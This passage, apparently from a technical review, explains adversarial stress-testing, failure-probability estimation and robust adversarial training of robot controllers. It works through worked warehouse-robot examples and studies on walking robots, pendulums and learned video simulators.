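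The most usable result is a formula for the chance of success $p$, given the friction coefficient $\mu$ and the mass $m$ in kilograms:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.469+3.691\,\mu-0.419\,m-1.400\,\mu m.$$

Kim places the failure boundary where $p$ is 50 per cent. For a 0.1 kg object, this requires a friction coefficient of 0.43. For a 1 kg object, Kim gives 0.62, but the formula gives 0.82.

The arm fails half the time at this boundary, so the boundary is not a safe operating limit. Kim's own test for deployment requires a success rate of at least 92 per cent, which the formula predicts for the 0.1 kg object only when the friction coefficient reaches about 1.11. Yet Kim suggests operating limits of a friction coefficient above 0.49 and a mass below 0.94 kg, based partly on the 50 per cent boundary. An object with a coefficient of 0.5 and a mass of 0.9 kg meets both limits, but the formula predicts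 only a 35 per cent chance of success. These predictions average over the other six parameters, so the arm would do better where those are favourable.

Success is also a poor measure of safety. At low friction, the most common failure was running out of time, which harms nobody, but at the highest friction levels it was a collision. An engineer who used the formula to choose grippier objects would get fewer failures, but a larger share would be collisions. Estimating a safety margin would require fitting Kim's model to collisions alone.

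Even 20,000 runs cover an eight-dimensional space sparsely. A grid with ten values per parameter would need 100 million. The 10,000 runs of the first stage correspond to a grid with about three values per parameter (Kim gives 5.6, but the eighth root of 10,000 is 3.2). A range "tested without failure" may therefore contain large regions that no run came near. Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure coverage, such as the average distance from the points of a regular grid to the nearest test. These measures show how much of the space is untested, but not whether the untested space contains a failure.

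### Estimating the probability of failure

ROBOGATE's success rates do not measure how often an arm would fail in a factory, because the runs covered all settings evenly, whereas some settings occur more often than others in a factory. To estimate a failure probability, engineers have to weight the results for each condition by how often it occurs.

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw disturbances from the assumed distribution and count the failures, but this takes many runs when failures are rare. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about $10^{-r}$ to within 10 per cent takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs. The warehouse robot, with a failure probability of 0.9 per cent, would need about 11,000 runs. A robot that fails once in a million encounters would need 100 million.

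Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing disturbances from a different distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and correcting for the exaggeration afterwards:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ causes a failure}].$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the likelihood of disturbance $x_i$ in normal use, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the warehouse, engineers could centre the sampled errors on the nearest collision, at 0.13 m and 0.20 s, instead of on zero. About half the runs would then end in a collision. A collision exactly at the new centre would count as only 0.06 of a failure, because it is 0.06 times as likely in normal use as under $q$. About 270 of these runs would give the same accuracy as 11,000 ordinary ones.

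An adversary could help here, because $q$ can be centred on the failures it finds. But it may find only one of several kinds of failure. If the warehouse robot had a second flaw far from the first, the 270 runs would almost never trigger it, and the estimate would be too low but would probably look precise.

Another approach, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare failure from a series of more common events leading up to it, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. In the warehouse, one encounter in ten leaves the robot with less than about 0.19 m to spare, and 9.2 per cent of those end in a collision. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the same 0.9 per cent. Engineers can estimate each of these larger probabilities with far fewer runs, if they can generate more encounters like the close ones.

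Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a third approach, in which a cheap statistical model stands in for most of the simulator runs. The model is a Gaussian process. From the tests so far, it predicts the chance of failure at every untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three tests:

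1. One test goes where the model is most uncertain, so that the search doesn't overlook whole regions.
2. One goes to the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more exactly.
3. One goes to a predicted failure, chosen at random in proportion to how likely the setting is in normal use.

After each round, the researchers refit the model. At the end, they add up the likelihood of all the settings where the model predicts a failure. With two parameters, they do this on a grid of 250,000 points. That is too many to run in the real simulator, but the model takes very little time per point.

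The experiment to find out which kind of test matters used an artificial problem with a known answer and two separate failure regions. Each version of the search had 90 tests and was repeated with five random seeds.

| Tests used | Tests that ended in failure | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain settings only | 4% | 4% |
| Predicted boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
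| All three | 30% | 4% |

The search that caused the most failures had an error of 22 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the search that caused the fewest. Moss and colleagues attribute the poor result for the boundary tests to a lack of exploration, which leaves the search refining a single failure region. The same would be true of an adversary trained only to cause failures. However good it gets, the failures it causes are a poor basis for an estimate unless something else makes it search elsewhere.

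They then applied the full method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Each test was a simulated image from a landing approach, defined by the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. They assumed that the angle is usually close to 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of half a degree, and that detections matter more the closer the aircraft gets. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

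Of 999 tests, 571 ended in failure, but the estimated probability of failure was only 0.58 per cent. The method steered tests towards failures, so the share that failed was about 100 times the estimated probability. Random tests would have found about six failures in the same number of runs. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests. The researchers were using the method to supplement the evidence for the aircraft's certification by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

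The 0.58 per cent is the estimated probability of failure on a single image, not of a failed landing, because the network may get another chance a moment later. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure depends largely on the assumed angles and distances, and recommend learning these from recorded flights. Nobody knows this network's true failure probability, so the evidence that the estimate is accurate comes from the artificial problems.

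The method would suit the warehouse robot with its one bias and one delay, but not an adversary that picks a new error at every time step. In a 30-second run with ten scans a second, that adversary picks 300 errors, and a Gaussian process cannot cover 300 dimensions with a thousand tests. Engineers would have to describe the errors with a few numbers, such as their size, start and duration, and would then miss any failure that occurs only with a more complex pattern of errors.

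Some methods come with a statistical guarantee. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimate with a stated accuracy and confidence for a limited number of samples. The guarantee covers the error from running too few simulations, but the estimate still depends on the disturbance model the engineers supply.

For the warehouse robot, the disturbance model may well be the weaker part. Suppose the engineers estimate the spread of the bias and the delay from measurements on 30 robots. Each estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 13 per cent. If both estimates are too low by that much, the true collision probability is about 1.8 per cent instead of 0.9, and if both are too high, it is about 0.3 per cent. The engineers could narrow that range by measuring more robots, but not by running more simulations.

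## Retraining the robot against its adversary

When the adversary finds a failure, engineers can correct the design, restrict how the robot operates, or retrain its controller. In the warehouse collision with a lidar bias of 0.3 m and an extra delay of 0.2 s, the robot needs another 0.175 m to stop. If engineers correct the design so the controller brakes at a reported distance of 2.2 m instead of 2.0 m, the robot stops 0.025 m from the person in the same run. If they instead limit its speed to 1.4 m/s, it stops 0.02 m away.

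The first change makes the robot stop for people it could safely have passed, and the second makes every trip longer. But engineers can calculate the effect of either change in advance, and they know the rest of the controller is unchanged.

Restrictions can also cover outside conditions, like the wind limit proposed for the drone, or forbid particular actions. *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios* (Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a game for finding such rules for a home robot. A red team looks for hazardous scenarios in a simulated home, and after each success a blue team adds a rule, such as a ban on reaching for a fragile vase from above. The result would be a list of rules, each with the scenario that made it necessary.

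Dorofeev and colleagues have not yet reported any results for the game. In the only experiment they report, they trained an image classifier to recognise a can standing too close to the edge of a table. Its warnings were correct 99 per cent of the time, but it missed 31 per cent of the unsafe images.

A neural network controller has no braking threshold for an engineer to edit, so correcting it usually means retraining it. Retraining is the least predictable option, because training that removes one failure can change how the robot behaves in unrelated situations.

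### A game between two learners

Engineers could retrain the robot by replaying the failures they already have. However, a robot that trains against a fixed adversary can overfit, which means that it learns to counter those particular disturbances and little else. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method in which the adversary keeps learning too. The robot's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ compete over the same total reward:

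$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\; R(\mu,\nu),\qquad R(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the robot's command, $w_t$ is the disturbance, and $r$ is the robot's reward. The adversary receives $-r$, so it gains exactly what the robot loses. Training alternates between the two:

1. The robot trains for a number of rounds while the adversary's policy stays fixed.
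2. The adversary trains for a number of rounds while the robot's policy stays fixed.
3. The two steps repeat until the policies settle.

Unlike the rewards used in stress tests, this one is based on the robot's task rather than on a hazard. An adversary for the warehouse robot could earn a high reward by delaying deliveries without ever causing a collision. To prevent this, engineers would have to include a large penalty for collisions in the robot's own reward.

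Pinto and colleagues had their adversary push on simulated bodies, such as a pole balanced on a cart and a two-legged walker. They reasoned that a difference between the simulator and the real world acts like an extra force. Higher friction, for example, adds force against the direction of motion. A robot that has learned to withstand the adversary's pushes might therefore also cope with a floor it was not trained on.

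An experiment compared 50 adversarially trained policies for each of five tasks with policies trained without an adversary. When the body's mass or the floor's friction changed, the adversarially trained policies kept more of their performance. The benefit under normal conditions was smaller. The best adversarially trained policy scored 7 per cent more on one running task and 8 per cent more on the walker, but it was level or slightly behind on the other three.

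Ideally, training ends at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that this equilibrium is typically hard to find when both policies are neural networks. The alternating updates can also cycle. A walker may learn to lean left against pushes from the left, after which the adversary pushes from the right. The walker then learns to lean right, and the adversary goes back to pushing from the left.

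### When the adversary is too strong

Training needs an adversary that the robot can sometimes beat. Suppose the adversary is allowed to add up to 2 m to the warehouse robot's distance readings. To be safe against every such error, the robot would have to brake at a reported distance of about 3.6 m. Training would then produce a robot that avoids collisions but hardly moves in a busy aisle, so it can't do its job.

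Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, retested an older method of training robots alongside an adversary that interferes with their commands. On a simulated four-legged robot with no disturbance, the method scored 705, compared with 5,548 for ordinary training. On a running robot, it scored 1,461, compared with 9,745. The scores alone do not show whether these robots had become cautious or had failed to learn.

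A strong adversary can also make training unstable. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the states of a simulated walker during adversarial training. The walker spent much of its time collapsed, with its torso low and its speed near zero. A robot in that state learns little about walking from further attacks.

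Their remedy makes the adversary ease off when the robot is already at risk. They measure risk by adding up how far quantities such as the torso's height have passed a danger threshold, and subtract it from the adversary's reward. The walker then learned faster and more steadily than with an adversary that ignored the risk. Training went worst with an adversary that pushed harder in risky states.

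At the end, Wu and colleagues froze each robot and trained an adversary further against it. Their full method, which also changes how the robot estimates future reward, scored 300 on the walking task, compared with 258 for the best earlier adversarial method. With five training runs per method and standard deviations of about 50, this difference could be luck.

A disturbance budget is the more usual remedy. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes tuning the adversary's strength so that the robot gets enough adversarial training but can still reach its usual performance. This is sensible for training, but the tuned strength should not also set the budget for testing. If the warehouse robot can learn to cope with errors of up to 0.2 m, but real lidars sometimes err by 0.3 m, a test limited to 0.2 m would miss any failures caused by the larger errors.

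Engineers can also raise the adversary's strength gradually, or train a population of adversaries and have the robot face a different one from run to run. Vinitsky and colleagues proposed such populations in 2020. A population makes it harder for the robot to overfit to one adversary's behavior, but it doesn't limit how strong each adversary is, so each one still needs a budget.

### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

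A fixed budget limits the largest push but gives the adversary no reason to use less than the maximum. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change the objective so that large disturbances have to pay for themselves:

$$J=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}c_{k+1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\lVert w_k\rVert^{2}\right]}.$$

The numerator is the robot's total penalty for errors such as letting a pole tilt. The denominator is the total squared size of the disturbances $w_k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot tries to make the ratio small and the adversary tries to make it large.

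If the adversary doubles every force, the total squared disturbance in the denominator quadruples, so the ratio rises only if the cost more than quadruples. Suppose the cost is 2 and the total squared disturbance is 1, so the ratio is 2. If doubling the forces raises the cost to 6, the ratio falls to 1.5. If doubling them makes the pole fall and raises the cost to 10, the ratio rises to 2.5. The adversary is therefore rewarded for pushing harder only where the extra force does disproportionate damage.

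As written, the formula lets an adversary make the ratio arbitrarily large by pushing less and less, because the robot has some cost even when nothing disturbs it. In their algorithm, Lee and Lee add 1 to the terms they divide by, to keep the calculation stable. This should also prevent the problem, because shrinking an already tiny force then adds almost nothing to the reward.

The method was compared with six alternatives on two simulated tasks, balancing a single pendulum and a double one on a cart. Each method had 20 training runs. The tests used a constant sideways force instead of a learned adversary.

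| Task and test force | Cost with the ratio | Lowest cost among the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces in training) |
| Double pendulum, 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces in training) |
| Double pendulum, 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (adversary without the ratio) |
| Double pendulum, 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (adversary without the ratio) |
| Single pendulum, 0 | 1.91 | 0.59 (adversary without the ratio) |
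| Single pendulum, 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (adversary without the ratio) |

On the double pendulum, the ratio's advantage at forces up to 4 is far too large to be due to chance. At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of runs with the ratio and in 54 to 100 per cent with the main alternatives. The method did not help on the single pendulum, where the differences in the table could be due to chance. It also did badly on the double pendulum when the upper link was heavy and the lower one light, a mismatch that the training had not included.

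Lee and Lee suggest that the ratio helps most where an unrestrained adversary does the most harm to training. A fall ends the run in the double-pendulum task but not in the single one. Their suggestion is plausible, but two tasks are too few to confirm it. Testing with a constant force also shows only how the robot handles that force. A weaker push that changes direction at the right moment might still make the robot fall.

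### Two methods that do without an adversary network

A learned adversary is the wrong tool for some faults. In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Yang, Yang and colleagues trained a three-fingered robot hand and a small four-legged robot to keep working with damaged joints, which stayed stuck at random angles. The hand had to turn a valve by 180 degrees.

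The adversary here acts only once, choosing which joints to damage before the run begins. Yang and colleagues replaced its network with a greedy search because a single choice leaves nothing to plan, so it fits poorly into a Markov decision process, and because the many possible combinations of joints would make the network's action space too large. The search damages each joint in turn, keeps the one that hurts the robot's performance most, and then looks for the worst joint to add to it. For a hand with nine joints and up to two of them damaged, this takes 17 evaluations instead of the 45 needed to test every combination. The robot then trains with that damage until the next search.

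A greedy search can miss the worst pair. If two joints can compensate for each other, losing either does little harm, but losing both may make the task impossible. Yang and colleagues needed only cases that were hard enough for training, but engineers running a safety test would want to check all 45 pairs.

The controller also receives a list of the damaged joints, and training failed without this list. The real robot therefore needs a reliable way to detect its own damage. In a separate test, the researchers added random errors to the commands of the real hand, and it succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 3 of 30 for a controller trained without damage. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the controller trained without damage had already failed to turn the valve on the real hand with every joint intact.

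Nie and colleagues deal with errors in the robot's commands, and they calculate the worst error instead of training an adversary to find it. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given command. They add a second critic that assumes the worst error at every later step:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\right].$$

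Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and command, and $\delta$ is an error of at most $\epsilon$ in each part of the command. The algorithm finds $\delta$ approximately by following the critic's slope downwards. The robot then learns from a weighted mix of the ordinary and worst-case critics, each with 40 to 60 per cent of the weight. Because normal performance counts directly, the robot has less incentive to become overly cautious.

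The researchers tested the method in simulation with at least ten training runs per task. These are the scores for one version of it, under normal conditions and under their strongest attack.

| Task | Normal, new method | Normal, best alternative | Attacked, new method | Attacked, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 4,705 | 4,366 | 1,936 | 1,415 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,413 | 3,240 | 2,575 | 1,852 |
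| Four-legged robot | 3,135 | 2,964 | 523 | 58 |

Nie and colleagues highlight the 36.8 per cent gain for the walker under attack, but the standard errors are so large that the gain is only about as large as its uncertainty. The 39 per cent gain for the hopper is much more certain. Even with the new method, the attack lowered the walker's score to 59 per cent below normal, so the training reduced the weakness without removing it.

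### Repairs that later attacks defeated

Attack and defence can also adapt to each other without reinforcement learning. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write and revise the programs on both sides, while the agents' underlying language models stayed the same. After each generation, the agents could read the opposing programs and the results before writing new versions.

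One experiment used a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk 3 m across flat ground. In each of eight generations, five attack programs interfered with the robot's messages or commands, and one defence program had to cope with all five. The researchers ran each attack once without the defence and three times with it. In tests with no attack, the robot always reached its goal, both with and without the defence.

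Without the defence, 30 of the 40 attack runs disrupted the walk. With the defence, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against those 30 attacks. The other ten attacks had been harmless in their single run without the defence, but the robot failed in 16 of the 30 runs that used them with the defence. Either those attacks work only some of the time, or the attack and the defence together caused failures that neither caused alone.

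Some of the defence's repairs worked. For example, it learned to reject implausible sensor readings, which restored the walk against one attack in two of three runs. Later attacks kept their false readings within the limits the defence accepted. A second experiment, with a simulated self-driving car, followed the same pattern. A repair in the third generation got the car to its goal in all five runs, but in the fourth generation an attack exploited one of the repair's rules and the run ended in a collision.

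Benaharon and colleagues ran only one series of eight generations for each machine, on simple tasks, so the success rates may not carry over to other robots. The attackers also had access to the defence program, so their attacks differ from ordinary faults such as a dirty lens or a worn brake. But the study shows how a repair can work against the attack that prompted it and fail against the next one. The researchers recommend keeping old attacks and testing every new defence against them as well.

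### Testing the retrained robot with a new adversary

An adversary that caused a collision in every run before retraining may cause none afterwards. This is weak evidence of safety, because the robot has just learned to beat that adversary. In the notation of the two-player game,

$$\min_{\nu} R(\mu_{\text{new}},\nu)\;\le\; R(\mu_{\text{new}},\nu_{\text{old}}).$$

The left side is the retrained robot's score against the worst possible adversary, and the right side is its score against the old adversary. Testing against the old adversary can therefore overestimate the robot's safety but never underestimate it.

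Suppose engineers retrain the warehouse robot against the adversary from the noise example, which causes a collision every time by holding the reported distance at 2.01 m for three scans. After retraining, the robot brakes whenever three scans in a row show the same distance while its wheels are turning. It now brakes at a true distance of 1.70 m and stops 0.125 m from the person, so the old adversary's success rate drops from 100 per cent to zero.

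A new adversary with the same 0.31 m limit can let the reported distance fall slowly:

| True distance | Error | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15 m | 0.01 m | 2.16 m |
| 2.00 m | 0.11 m | 2.11 m |
| 1.85 m | 0.21 m | 2.06 m |
| 1.70 m | 0.31 m | 2.01 m |

No two readings are the same, so the new rule never applies. By the next scan the person is 1.55 m away, but the robot needs 1.575 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.22 m/s. The retraining has removed one pattern of errors without fixing the underlying weakness.

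Pinto and colleagues tested this way in 2017, freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it. The adversarially trained policies still did better than the ordinary ones, but the new adversary could apply only the kind of force that the robots had trained against. For a safety test, engineers should also allow disturbances that were absent from training, and should start the adversary from several sets of random weights so that it does not begin with the old one's learned behavior.

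The new adversary should also have a reward designed for testing. An adversary that is rewarded for delaying deliveries, or that eases off when the robot is in danger, as in Wu and colleagues' method, can train the robot well but still miss the collisions that matter.

Replaying the old failures is still worthwhile, because it takes only a few runs and shows whether retraining has brought back a fault that engineers had fixed. The robot may now move differently, though, so a disturbance recorded at a fixed time can arrive at a harmless moment. If the new adversary finds another failure and the engineers retrain the robot again, they need another adversary for the retrained robot.

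## From simulation to the physical robot

An adversary finds a robot's failures in a simulator. The simulator can produce failures that the physical robot would never have, and the adversary cannot find real failures that the simulator is unable to represent.

If the warehouse robot's lidar reads 0.3 m too long, the real robot stops 0.125 m from the person. The simulator passes on commands only every 0.1 s, whereas the real brakes receive them at once. A brake command that just misses one of these steps waits almost 0.1 s, so the simulated robot travels up to 0.15 m farther than the real one and hits the person.

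Now suppose the real brakes lose 30 per cent of their force when hot. The robot then needs about 2.06 m to stop and hits a person 2.0 m ahead, even with a perfect lidar. If the simulated brakes always work at full force, no adversary can find this collision, however long it trains.

Engineers can investigate the first error because they have a recorded failure. The second leaves no record in the simulator, so engineers can discover it only from evidence outside the simulator, for example by measuring the real brakes or studying accidents.

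### Why an adversary finds a simulator's faults

If the person stands at a random distance, the late brake command causes the false collision in about one run in six. An adversary that controls both the lidar error and the person's position can cause it every time. The adversary earns the same reward whether the collision comes from the robot's design or from the simulator's time step, so training makes it better at exploiting both.

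Rewarding likely disturbances does not solve this, because the likelihood term measures how probable the disturbances are, not how accurate the simulated physics is. If a simulator fault turns a tiny disturbance into a crash, the adversary gets more reward for exploiting that fault than for exposing a real weakness that requires a large disturbance. It may then settle on the simulator fault and never find the real weakness.

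Reinforcement learning is known for exploiting whatever its environment allows, which is usually a nuisance. In Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, Nathan Lambert argues that engineers can use this tendency. He wants companies that already run their control software in advanced simulators to train an agent that exploits the controller, because the worst failures are often ones no engineer would have thought of.

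Lambert's example is a robot that moves objects from a pile onto a conveyor belt. The adversary chooses the objects' shapes and weights and the speed of the belt. It might find objects that slip out of a weak grip or fall off the belt after landing on it. It might also find shapes that the robot could never pick up, which Lambert considers less interesting. He reports no experiment, though he later added that a couple of companies had told him they were doing this.

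Lambert is concerned with faults in the controller, but the same search can also help engineers debug the simulator. From the false collision in the warehouse, the engineers would learn that the time step is too long. They could then shorten it and run the search again, with one fewer fault for the adversary to exploit.

### Checking a failure in four steps

Each step costs more than the one before, so most false failures should drop out before anyone switches on a robot.

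1. Engineers replay the recorded disturbances from the same starting state and look for the moment at which the run goes wrong. They then repeat the run with new random seeds. If the failure appears with only one seed, it may be a numerical accident or a real but rare event.
2. They vary the simulator's settings. With a time step of 0.01 s, the late brake command costs the warehouse robot at most 0.015 m. It stops at least 0.11 m from the person, and the false collision disappears.
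3. They repeat the run in a second simulator with a different physics engine. Programs differ in how they calculate contact and friction, so a failure that depends on one program's shortcuts will often vanish in the other.
4. They reproduce the failure on the physical robot, in a form that cannot hurt anyone. In the warehouse, they could replace the person with a foam block and add 0.3 m to the lidar readings in software.

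The second step needs some judgement. A failure that depends on the simulator's time step is suspect, because the time step has no counterpart in the real world. Friction does, so a failure that occurs only on a slippery floor may be real, and the engineers should measure the floor before they dismiss the failure.

Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence if both make the same simplification, such as leaving out brake heating. A recorded disturbance may come at a harmless moment if the robot moves slightly differently in the second simulator, so engineers should also run the trained adversary there.

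Engineers should compare the physical robot's whole movement with the simulated robot's, not only the outcome. If the simulated robot hits the block because it brakes late, and the real one hits it because a wheel slips, the two failures need different fixes.

### Learned attacks on a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took learned attacks from simulation to hardware. They attacked two neural-network controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

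The first controller was simple and received only the robot's own motion and joint readings. The second, by Miki and colleagues, also received measurements of the ground's height. A team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition in underground environments. Its training included domain randomisation, in which engineers randomly vary the simulated conditions, sensor noise and pushes so that the controller will cope with the real world.

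With the simple controller, the simulated robot walked forwards at 0.4 m/s while the learned adversary pushed its body with up to 100 N in each horizontal direction. The adversary made the robot fall every time, whereas four conventional push tests within the same limits, including random pushes and brief shoves, caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

Shi and colleagues also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack this controller by joystick, using pushes and false steering commands. Only three made the robot fall. Their runs averaged 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 s, compared with 1.38 s for a learned adversary with similar controls. Each volunteer had only five minutes, whereas the adversary had already been trained, so the contest shows that the weakness is hard to guess, but not that people are unable to find it.

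For the Miki controller, the adversary had three kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Limit |
|---|---|
| False walking command, forwards or sideways | 0.5 m/s in either direction |
| False turning command | 0.5 rad/s in either direction |
| Error in the estimated orientation of the body | 3° in either direction |
| Force on the feet | 15 N in either direction |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 s, so it needed at least 0.2 s to go from zero to its maximum. The researchers based the orientation limit on a test that compared the robot's own orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements as the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3°.

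Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or forces) made the robot fall, but any two kinds together did. The controller would therefore have passed tests that applied only one kind at a time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced attacks that jumped back and forth between the limits, which real orientation errors rarely do. To get smoother ones, Shi and colleagues added a penalty to the adversary's objective:

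$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(-\mathbf 1_{\text{alive}}+r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta^{i}\rVert_\infty .$$

The adversary loses a point for every step that the robot survives, and $r_t^{\text{aux}}$ rewards it for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its joints. In the last term, $\theta^i$ are the weights in layer $i$ of the adversary's network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly, so a smaller product means a smoother attack.

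Lambert suggests that an adversary could use the negative of the robot's own reward. Shi and colleagues tried this, and the adversary failed to make the robot fall. The robot collects penalties for as long as it walks badly and stops collecting them when it falls, so the adversary gained more from clumsy walking than from a fall.

### The same attack on the real robot

For the hardware test, the researchers used only false commands and orientation errors, which they could feed to the controller in software. They left out the forces on the feet because they could not reproduce them accurately. The robot walked on flat ground, and the researchers stopped each successful attack before the robot hit the floor.

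| Test | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Miki controller, orientation errors scaled down to at most 2° | Stayed up | Stayed up |
| Miki controller, orientation errors up to 3° | Fell | Lost its balance |
| Fine-tuned controller, new adversary, errors up to 5° | Stayed up | Stayed up |

The simulator and the robot agree in every row, which is good evidence that this weakness is in the controller. It covers only one kind of attack on one kind of ground, and Shi and colleagues do not report how many hardware runs they did. In simulation, they also found an adversary that turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before making it fall. Nobody has confirmed that attack on a physical robot, and contact with a stair edge is harder to simulate than a false orientation reading.

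The first row shows that the controller's margin for this combination is at most 3°, but it does not prove that the controller withstands every error of up to 2°. The researchers scaled down an attack that had worked at 3°, and an adversary trained at 2° might have found a different attack that succeeded.

The errors are realistic in size, since the robot's own estimate was off by almost as much on an easy floor. Their timing is less realistic, because they would have to coincide with unhelpful walking commands.

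To repair the controller, Shi and colleagues continued training it in simulation. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot faced the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this share small so that the robot would not become too cautious. In this training, the adversary could use all three kinds of disturbance, including the forces.

A fair test of retraining requires a new adversary, so the researchers trained one against the fine-tuned controller. The new adversary failed even with orientation errors of up to 5°. On the physical robot, the fine-tuned controller also withstood extra pushes from the operator during the attack. In other trials, the robot quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress with the original controller, and reacted more robustly with the fine-tuned one. These demonstrations suggest that the fine-tuning also helped in conditions the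 adversary could not create, but the researchers did not report success rates.

The fine-tuned controller followed walking commands about as well as before. Across four types of terrain, the average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s. The average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 Nm, and on rough ground it fell by 1.76 Nm.

In simulation, the method also worked against a different four-legged robot, whose model predictive controller plans each movement with explicit equations instead of a neural network. The researchers did not repeat this attack on hardware.

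### Testing in learned video simulators

A conventional simulator calculates motion from equations engineers have written. A world model instead learns from recordings to predict what happens after a given action, often as video from the robot's cameras. It can show events that are hard to write equations for, such as coffee beans spilling from a bag. But it usually has no friction coefficient or time step that engineers could vary to check a suspicious failure, so they need other ways to tell whether the robot or the simulator caused it.

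*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) makes world models show failures that are possible but unlikely. The models it uses turn random noise into a video of the next few seconds. For a given scene and set of robot actions, the noise alone determines the video. StressDream adjusts the noise step by step until the video shows a specified event, such as a collision. It needs no adversary network because it can calculate how a change in the video would affect the score for how well the video shows that event.

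The score has two parts. The first uses a vision-language model's answer to whether the event occurs in the video, and StressDream increases the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The second keeps the noise statistically ordinary. The driving model's noise is a vector of 921,600 random numbers. When such a vector is drawn from a standard Gaussian, its length is almost always close to $\sqrt{921{,}600}=960$, so the method penalises vectors that are much longer or shorter. It also penalises noise with patterns that random numbers would not have.

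Seo and colleagues tested the second part of the score on a simulated toy car that turns the wrong way 20 per cent of the time. Because they knew the car's true dynamics, they could calculate which of 5,000 action sequences could actually end in failure. With both parts of the score, StressDream found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Without the second part, it often showed failures that could not happen.

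Of 100 recorded failures on real robot tasks, the world model predicted 54 per cent with random noise and 94 per cent with StressDream. It also predicted failures for some recordings in which the robot had succeeded. Some of those predictions may be false alarms, and others may reflect risky movements that happened to turn out well. A robot arm's success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent when such recordings were given less weight in training its controller, which suggests that many of the predictions were justified.

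The second part of the score can only keep the video within what the world model has learned, so if the model has learned the wrong physics, StressDream will search within the wrong physics. A driving model whose extra training data contained no collisions was also unable to show a crash, and in one example it made the other car disappear instead. Seo and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Engineers can reduce the second by including failures in the training data.

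Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, tested the world models themselves in *Where World Models Break*. They search for ordinary starting conditions under which a model's forecast is badly wrong. They run the same actions in a conventional simulator and count the difference between its result and the forecast as the world model's error. The method doesn't evaluate a robot controller, so every failure they find is due to the world model, as long as the conventional simulator is right.

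In the main task, an agent has to push a block to a goal from one of 12,016 permitted starting arrangements. The search method, BasinLens, combines a statistical model of the whole range of arrangements with small changes to the worst ones found so far. With 64 trials per search, it found a severe error in 54.7 per cent of searches, compared with 10.9 per cent for random choice and 40.6 per cent for an established search method. The difference between BasinLens and the established method could be due to chance.

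The researchers then tested whether these errors recur. They repeated selected arrangements with new random seeds, as in the first step of the checking procedure, and the average error was 1.31, slightly higher than the 1.19 for the standard starting position. In another experiment, they moved one object at a time to the next permitted position. The average error around the worst arrangements was 1.25, about twice as high as around middling or random ones. The model is therefore unreliable in certain regions, and engineers should be suspicious of any robot failure that an adversary finds there.

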